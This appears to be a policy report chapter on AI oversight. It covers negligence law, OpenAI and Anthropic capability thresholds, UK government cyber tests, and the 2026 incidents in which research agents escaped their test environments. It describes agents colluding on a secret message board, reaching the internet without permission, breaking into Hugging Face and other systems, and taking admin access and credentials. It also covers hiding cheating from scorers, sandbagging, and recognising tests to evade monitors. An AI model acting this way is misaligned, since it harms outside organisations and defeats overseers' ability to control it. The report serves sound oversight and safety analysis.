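### Requiring an overseer who can do the job

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an article in a Harvard law journal's online digest, Htin argues that the AI Act and SB 833 require an overseer to be present but do not ensure that the overseer is able to do the job. Even if both laws had taken effect on time, they might have put people in control rooms who couldn't oversee the AI.

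He cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people during a simulated fire. Although the robot had already malfunctioned in front of them, every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of using a clearly marked safe one. He also discusses a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been streaming a television programme. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family. Like Bainbridge, Htin thinks passive monitoring makes such lapses likely. He adds that a law requiring people to monitor in this way exposes them to blame for a badly designed system.

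The criticism fits SB 833 better than the AI Act. The California bill required annual training but did not require an agency to check whether its overseers could catch a mistake. The AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, and Article 14 mentions automation bias. But an engineer may know about automation bias and still accept a wrong recommendation, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to test for this. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, similarly complains that nobody has explained exactly how companies should meet the requirement or who the overseer should be.

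The amending law also weakened a more general duty. Organisations that supply or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it. They now have to support their staff's learning, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Htin would make companies liable for negligence if they put a person in charge of an AI system without designing the work around what people can do. One of his remedies is to make overseers think through a decision before seeing the machine's answer. For example, a judge would write down her reasoning before seeing an AI system's risk score, and the two would have to be reconciled if they conflicted. A grid engineer could do the same with a plan for restoring power, but not with a decision that must be made in two seconds. Htin also wants companies to train overseers on both normal operation and the ways their systems fail.

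He uses a formula from American negligence law to decide which precautions a company owes. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a blackout would cost £50 million and the grid company's drill without AI costs £67,000 a year, as in the earlier example. Skipping the drill is negligent if holding it would cut the annual chance of a blackout by more than about 0.13 percentage points, or one in 750. If the company also has to keep 20 extra field engineers, at a total of £1.4 million a year, the drill and the engineers together would have to cut the chance by almost 3 percentage points for skipping them to be negligent.

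Nobody knows how much either would reduce the risk, so a court would struggle to apply the formula. Victims also can't sue for negligence until they have suffered harm. The threat of a lawsuit could still make companies prepare earlier, but only if they expect to lose.

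## Capability thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

The EU set a date for its oversight duties to take effect, then changed it. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require safeguards once tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR with first proposing such policies.

If models improve faster than expected, capability thresholds require safeguards sooner. But this approach still depends on tests that a model can't fool, and on a company that is willing to wait if its safeguards aren't ready.

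### What OpenAI requires at each threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three AI abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It focuses on "severe harm", meaning an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. The £50 million blackout in the earlier example would fall far below this threshold, though OpenAI says its safeguards also address smaller harms.

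Each ability has two thresholds. In cybersecurity, a model is *High* if it removes an obstacle to attacking on a large scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is *Critical* if it can do either of the following:

- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help;
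- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI must protect a High model against misuse before releasing it. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The earlier deadline makes sense because a model that can break into well-defended systems could attack its developer's own network before any customer uses it.

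The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying a safeguard is much easier than building one, but another part of the framework mostly addresses this by requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. However, the April 2025 version sets out security controls only for High models. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

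For infrastructure, the High threshold may matter more than the Critical one. Many small water and electricity companies are poorly defended, so an attacker might not need a Critical model to disrupt them. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* described High as including meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into industrial systems. AI could therefore gain the capacity to control a poorly defended site long before a model reaches the Critical threshold.

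### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's models went through both cyber thresholds in 2026:

- *5 February.* OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High as a precaution. The company relied on training the model to refuse harmful requests, on software that looked for misuse, and on action against people who misused it.
- *7 August.* After several days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, was Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and tools, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new rules.
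- *18 August.* OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.
- *28 August.* OpenAI restarted that run under new safety and security requirements.
- *1 September.* OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. The safeguards now included stronger training to refuse harmful requests and monitors that could automatically stop the model if it seemed to be exceeding its permissions.
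- *3 September.* Some cybersecurity customers got access to the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, and other paying customers were to follow, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the designation. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks on both.

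An accident, rather than the threshold, led to one of the pauses. OpenAI stopped the two weeks of training after the Hugging Face incident, in which other OpenAI models broke into an outside company's systems. The ability tests led to tighter rules for Astra, but the accident had already exposed gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. Until then, the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run that used tools.

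### The AI Security Institute's simulated attacks

OpenAI tested its own model, so independent evidence is valuable. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model succeeds if it steals sensitive data from a protected database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours.

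Models improved quickly on the test. In a 2026 paper describing it, Folkerts and colleagues found that GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8 with the same computing budget. In April the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps.

The institute also has a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower, which is closer to the equipment that runs a power station or a waterworks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* said that no model had yet completed it. Soon afterwards, Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reported that Mythos had completed it, according to the institute's update of 13 May. This report is second-hand and gives its figures cautiously.

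| Model and date of report | Full network attack | Industrial control simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, about the start of May 2026 | 2 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos, 13 May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | About 3 of 10 attempts |

These results are evidence of capacity, but they don't show that a model could shut down a real power station. The institute's simulations had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Real plants may also have mechanical protections that software can't override.

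Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model that succeeds twice in ten could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 6% to 51% (a 95% confidence interval), so the first two rows don't show which model is better. A model with a true success rate of 20% will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, so ten failures don't prove that a model cannot attack a plant.

### Whether the tests find the ability in time

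Test results depend on how hard the testers try. Folkerts and colleagues found that giving a model ten times the computing budget improved its results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the tester. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available tools. Even so, someone may find a way to get more out of the model after its release, when it is hard to withdraw.

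Tests can also become too easy. To find a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If the model completes nearly all of them, METR can tell only that its horizon is longer than the tasks can measure. The 16-hour limit of METR's current tasks is already shorter than the institute's 20-hour network attack. OpenAI had a similar problem when Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. The company worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

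A test that is too easy can still show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but not how far past it the model is or how soon the next model will reach a higher one. A company needs that information to decide when to start building safeguards.

There is also a delay between a model gaining an ability and the company recognising it. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to "Critical", though it sensibly tightened controls at the start of that period instead of waiting for certainty. But Astra had whatever ability it had before the tests began, and OpenAI's staff were already working with the model. In the timing condition, the threshold date is the day people discover *c*, which may be well after *c* itself.

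Testing a model for a dangerous ability can cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The Hugging Face break-in began during a cyber test. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* reported that the AI Security Institute's research system had carried out sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people over the internet. Testers therefore need secure environments before they know whether a model is dangerous enough to require them.

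### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested might hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would outside the test.

Astra did well enough for OpenAI to give it the highest rating, so hidden ability does not seem to have been the problem. If OpenAI suspects a model of sandbagging, its framework offers the cautious option of assuming that the model is as capable as it plausibly could be.

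Hidden bad behaviour is harder to deal with. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging if Astra behaves the same way in real use, but less so if it detected that it was being tested.

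Suppose a model would exceed its permissions in 20% of real cases, but recognises 95% of tests as tests and stays within its permissions in those. It will exceed them in only 1% of all tests. A tester who runs 100 tests will see one violation on average, and will see none more than a third of the time.

Nobody has published figures like these for Astra. However, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of OpenAI's safety documentation for its November models, quotes the company as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz thinks the earlier model already recognised many tests, sometimes without any mention of this in its written reasoning.

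One way round this is to stop relying on the model's good behaviour. OpenAI's framework suggests that testers train a hostile agent, or act as one, and measure how often the monitors catch it. A company that did this would learn whether it could stop a badly behaved model, even without knowing whether it had one. But many of OpenAI's monitors read the model's written reasoning, and the company reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

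### Building safeguards in the time left

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, 183 days after it began treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High. It had known that it would need safeguards for Critical models at least since the second version of its framework came out, almost 16 months before the announcement. Yet it tightened many of its controls only in July and August 2026, when it was already working with Astra. This suggests that thresholds can prompt companies to act but don't ensure that they act early.

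The new safeguards were substantial. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other protections might catch some of the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, a considerable amount for a company short of chips.

However, no developer has made a system that people can't misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its experts found weaknesses in every system they tested, though getting round one model's safeguards took them 40 times as much effort as getting round those of a model released six months earlier. Better safeguards can therefore delay misuse considerably, but the delay helps only if people use it, for instance to repair flaws in infrastructure before attackers find them.

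A safeguard may also fail to carry over to the next model. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models resisted misuse less well than before, and had to adjust which requests the models refused. In late September, it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within its permissions or telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), published when GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. A threshold based only on ability would have missed these problems with the model's behaviour.

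In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then had up to 30 minutes to decide whether it was a false alarm before they were supposed to pause the work. Even if OpenAI met both limits, an hour could pass before a pause, and Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. By November, OpenAI had added a central control that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. People or monitors still have to notice the problem and give the order.

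Safeguards can also cause problems for customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's monitors might wrongly flag legitimate work as misuse. Someone using ChatGPT may be able to review the action, but if a company connects its own software to Astra, the task stops. A grid company that relied on such an agent could lose it in the middle of a job because of a false alarm at OpenAI. It would need a manual fallback for interruptions caused by the developer's oversight as well as for the model's mistakes.

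GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public at the High level for AI self-improvement, meaning roughly that it helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. If such models speed up AI development more than they speed up work on safeguards, their successors will reach the next threshold with less of that work done.

### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

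It's hard to say whether OpenAI met the requirement to halt development. It stopped some of the work on Astra, continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and restarted its largest run four days before it formally designated Astra as Critical. If its August posts count as specifying a Critical standard, the company can argue that it complied. But it had expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the document on 18 August. OpenAI seems not to have published a successor to the April 2025 version, so outsiders can't compare what it did with a standard that it wrote down beforehand.

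The framework also leaves the final decision to OpenAI's chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, makes recommendations and can challenge decisions, but the company's leaders choose its members and can decide without it. A board committee can review the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, publicly announce the change, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than a general right to keep up with competitors, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

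The staff responsible for the tests have changed repeatedly. OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 under Aleksander Madry and later moved him to other work, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the work. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team in July and moved senior staff elsewhere. OpenAI denied this and told ETV Bharat that the leaders for each type of risk reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, treats the matter as disputed. Both accounts could be partly true if the same people are doing the work under a different structure. Neither account shows whether anyone in that structure can delay a release that the rest of the company wants, which is what matters for oversight.

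OpenAI has since allowed outside organisations to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first to do so. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the use of safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Both changes should make it harder for the company to overlook a weak safeguard, but under the published framework OpenAI's leaders still decide what to do about one.

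### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the safety levels of biological laboratories, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. The company promised to pause training if its models were about to need stronger safeguards than it could provide. The 2024 version of the policy allowed Anthropic to consider lower safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones, though people often describe the promise as unconditional.

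Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. The policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company publishes safety goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and describes dangers and safeguards in regular "Risk Reports". It would consider delaying development if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant, but it no longer promises to stop if it lacks that lead.

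Anthropic's reasons were that tests had often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that a single company could not provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting its models from theft by the most capable states. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic alone stopped.

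Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told Time that the change showed Anthropic moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's abilities. He welcomed the plans for more openness, but worried that without sharp thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

Another objection is that a threshold does little if the developer doesn't pause when safeguards are late. Suppose a dangerous ability is six months away and the safeguards will take nine. Under the old rule, Anthropic would hold back the model for three months, which would move *c* later. Under the new one, it could carry on and publish a report about the risk, so people would know more about the risk but would still be exposed to it for three months.

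Anthropic's best reply is that its rivals would expose people to the risk anyway. This is a good argument about attacks, because attackers can use whichever model has the weakest safeguards. It is weaker for accidents during a company's own training and tests, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, because a developer that pauses at least prevents its own model from causing an accident.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 also bear on the claim that a company can't stop alone without falling too far behind its competitors. OpenAI said that its 11-day pause in September, which followed another incident, had "a real competitive cost". It still released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. A company can evidently survive a pause of a few weeks, but nobody has yet tested whether one would hold back for a year while a competitor caught up.

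## The AI agents that reached outside systems in summer 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times after its AI agents had got past the controls around them. The dates of such incidents roughly show how far oversight lagged behind what agents could do. The most useful dates are when an agent first did something unauthorized, when the developer noticed, when somebody stopped it, and when the public or the people affected found out.

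### From a stray message to Hugging Face

The best-documented incident ended with OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. It began while OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. The company ran many copies of them as separate agents, and many of these had no permission to use the internet or contact one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates:

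- *12 May.* During a training run, an agent left a note for other agents. This was the first entry on what became an unauthorized message board.
- *26 May.* An agent reached the internet without permission. By the end of the month, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.
- *4 July.* The agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff began to investigate the next day.
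- *8 July.* OpenAI finished rebuilding the service, which happened to erase the message board, and cybersecurity tests resumed. Agents set up a new board and were back on the internet the same day.
- *9 July.* An agent broke into an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company.
- *11 July.* Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service.
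- *19 July.* Agents gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and to start stopping the tests.
- *20 July.* OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. It said so publicly the next day.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach, a blogger who summarises the company's own timeline. The Record reports in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and notified law enforcement while still not knowing who was responsible. A week after Hugging Face cut off access, OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own.

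The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took complete control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). At OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the new message board by 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests, so at most about 6% of them used the board.

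The investigators did not check how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, because their agreement with the company excluded those questions. The dates on which OpenAI's staff noticed signs of the incident therefore come mostly from the company's own account. That account is fairly credible because it is unflattering to OpenAI, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that there were no earlier signs.

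### Who could have stopped the agents

OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time, and its staff had several reasons to do so before 11 July. One team saw the message board in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers did not understand the wider significance of the traffic they had seen until an audit in July.

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Axios reports that staff traced the activity to agents using the message board to move through OpenAI's network. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. They evidently had a say in whether it continued, and they knew agents had caused the alarm, but they seem to have thought the problem was contained.

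The third opportunity came on 5 July, after the crash. Security staff closed the route they knew about and rebuilt the service. The leaders of this response did not know about the message board or how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen some of this activity more than a month earlier. They therefore let the tests restart with the same models.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point in this period, but the information that would have justified stopping them was scattered among several groups of staff. Knight Capital had a similar problem with its 97 ignored emails. OpenAI has since set clearer rules for when staff must pass on a concern, who must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. The restart rule may matter most, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in tests that OpenAI had restarted three days earlier.

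Better monitoring might have helped people put the facts together sooner. OpenAI did not run its monitoring software on these tests, but it says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from this incident, so it might do worse against something unfamiliar. Even an alert on 10 July would have come after the break-in at Modal's customer.

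Hugging Face, by contrast, knew about the attack and could shut the agents out of its own systems, but could not stop them at their source or warn their owner. OpenAI kept running the tests for six days after Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.

People may not have ended the attack. METR found that the agents' activity wound down after many of their runs ended early on 12 July, a day before Hugging Face cut them off. The investigators did not know why those runs ended. If OpenAI had given the agents more time, Hugging Face might have faced a larger attack when it cut them off.

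Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, or about one every 22 seconds. At that pace, the agents could take about 80 more actions in the 30 minutes OpenAI now allows its staff to rule out a false alarm.

### Breaches that nobody noticed for months

Anthropic found its own incidents only because it looked for them after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the live systems of real organisations without permission, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). The six runs made up three incidents, involving three models and three organisations. The earliest was in April. In another, harmful code that Claude Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 computers belonging to people unconnected with the test.

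Anthropic disclosed these breaches on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. The search was fairly quick, so nearly all of the delay came from nobody having searched earlier. Occasional spot checks would probably not have helped much, because only about one run in 23,500 was affected. A reviewer who picked 10,000 runs at random would have had roughly a 36% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

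A case in Australia took a similar time to come to light. An AI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, but nobody told the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days later. The dates don't show how much of the delay came from failing to notice the access and how much from failing to report it. Either way, the government could not look for damage during that time because it didn't know about the intrusion.

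In the table, the days in brackets count from the first unauthorized act, and a dash marks a missing date.

| Incident | First unauthorized act | Developer understood it | Stopped | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents inside OpenAI's systems | 12 May | 19 July (68 days) | From 19 July (68 days) | 5 August (85 days) |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July (9 days) | 13 July (2 days) | 16 July by Hugging Face (5 days); 21 July by OpenAI (10 days) |
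| Anthropic's earliest breach | April | 21 to 30 July (82 to 120 days) | — | 30 July (91 to 120 days) |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | — | — | 10 September, to the government (84 days) |

In the first row, the date of understanding is 19 July, although a team at OpenAI had seen signs of the activity in late May. The disclosure date is 5 August because OpenAI revealed the agents' earlier collaboration that day, about two weeks after it admitted the attack on Hugging Face.

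Hugging Face reacted much faster than either AI developer, but it is an unusual victim because it builds AI tools and used AI-based defences to find the agents. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that similar intrusions could easily have done more damage at organisations with weaker defences. A small water company might not notice an intruder within two days, and it might have nobody on duty who could tell an AI agent from an ordinary fault.

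Meta then disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had breached another company's systems during a test, according to Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. These incidents may have been much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but the incidents with published dates are evidently only a small share of the total.

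### What the companies paused

OpenAI first isolated the research model that had done most of the damage and delayed some of its training. In August, OpenAI paused training for two weeks and delayed its largest run. Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training too. In its August post, "Improving our alignment and security efforts", Anthropic said it had halted cyber tests run by outside organisations and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks.

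OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, though OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October.

OpenAI responded much faster in September. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI dated the incident to 20 September, and an 11-day pause ending on 1 October must have begun that same day. In the spring, nearly eight weeks passed between an agent's first unauthorized internet access and the security alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. The comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI was looking for this kind of behaviour in September, but it suggests that a developer can shorten the gap considerably once an accident has given it a reason to.

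During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had found. The company said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hidden from its monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several more weaknesses from a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

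### The UN panel's conclusion

On 21 September the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members, published its first brief on a particular problem, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief presents the Hugging Face incident as a warning of one way people could lose control of AI. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations.

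*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, mainly concludes that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. One success is weak evidence, since safeguards that worked only half the time would still have a 50% chance of stopping a single incident. The panel's more important point is that the agents will change. Greater ability can help an agent with an unwanted goal find loopholes and hide what it is doing. The panel adds that today's safeguards may not work against agents that understand them and can plan around them.

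According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the brief also describes several layers of protection failing at once, including network isolation, monitoring and response. This makes the conclusion more convincing, because people would have more reason to trust the safeguards as a whole if one layer had failed and the next had caught the agents quickly.

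The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI's staff could stop their agents once they understood what was happening, but failed to constrain them for 68 days. Whether the incident meets the definition depends on how much weight one gives to "reliably". Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as saying that OpenAI lost control of "a big chunk" of its own computers. This is a fair description of that part of the company, but it doesn't imply that OpenAI as a whole could no longer control its models.

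### How close it came to a takeover attempt

Paul Christiano, who gave three lectures on AI takeover in November 2026, offers the most alarming reading of the incident. According to the published introduction to the lectures, he thinks it followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The agents communicated in secret, pooled their work, broke into another company, and finally took over the computers that were running their own tests. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and previously led AI safety work at the US government's main AI agency, but he spoke only for himself in the lectures.

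The introduction also notes that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and were not trying to take over completely. Christiano thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that the odds would be about even if people built AI in the fastest and easiest way. He says that no model or comparable set of past events can supply such a number, so these are personal judgements. He also argues for slowing AI development, but his account of the incident does not depend on that advice.

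Other people see the incidents more as evidence of badly run tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test so that it did have access, and Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise. This misunderstanding doesn't fully explain what happened, because in one run Claude wrote in its reasoning that its planned action would be a real attack, and "not okay", if the internet was real. It then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead.

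Training is another reason that poor test setup doesn't fully explain what OpenAI's agents did. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the main research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and some received rewards for it. Unauthorized communication also became more common during the run. A model that has learned to look for gaps in a test environment will take that habit into the next one, even though a developer can close a particular gap in days.

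The tests encouraged the agents to persist. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the cybersecurity test, and some of those 198 were impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from this group. Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed the scoring software would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. According to OpenAI, none of this improved their scores.

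These aims were limited, and so was much of the behaviour. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents found the message board and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. The investigators found that agents made extensive efforts to hide cheating from the scoring software, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This matters for Christiano's comparison because a takeover attempt would have to overcome people as well as scoring software.

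An agent can do a great deal of damage while pursuing a small aim. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. A power-seeking agent would collect much the same things. OpenAI also disclosed in November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. The company is not sure why. That case is hard to explain as excessive effort on an assigned task.

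Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word treats software as a person and hides other important questions. The objection applies here because the word draws attention away from the staff who let the tests continue on 27 June. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Anadolu that the incidents are not the science-fiction scenario of AI escaping human control. He also suspects that AI companies exaggerate them to advertise their models' capabilities. Companies do have that motive, but it can't explain Hugging Face's report, which came out before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved.

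The disagreement is mainly about whether the missing parts of a takeover attempt would appear in more capable agents, and the 2026 incidents do not settle it. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with AI's abilities. The timing of the incidents supports her claim, at least for that summer, because agents acted for weeks or months before their developers understood what they had done.

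The agents reached real systems without permission, and in OpenAI's case briefly took over part of their developer's infrastructure. Nobody has shown that they gained lasting control of any infrastructure or interrupted electricity, water or another essential service. OpenAI could isolate its research model without cutting off any customers, because the model was not on sale and no outside service relied on it. Stopping the same agents would have been much harder if a power company had been using them to run its grid.

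## Proposals of autumn 2026 to slow AI until oversight is ready

By autumn 2026, some people who build AI were asking for rules that would slow them down. They disagreed about how much to slow down and who should enforce it, but they broadly agreed that the extra time should be used to get oversight working before AI could do irreversible damage.

### Why slow down before the danger arrives

In his November lectures, Christiano argued that people should probably slow AI development now, because they don't yet have the security, governance and risk management to slow it sharply later. To halt a dangerous training run, for example, a government would have to know about the run, have the legal power to stop it and be able to check that it had stopped.

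Suppose, for illustration, that governments need 18 months to build these brakes and that AI, at its present pace, will be able to seize critical infrastructure in 12 months. Even if governments start today, they will be six months late. If developers halve their pace, the dangerous capacity arrives in 24 months, six months after the brakes are ready. In the timing condition, slowing down makes *c* later but does not shorten the lead time.

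A difficulty with slowing AI now is that it also requires a way to restrain development, which for the moment would mostly have to be the companies' own willingness to stop.

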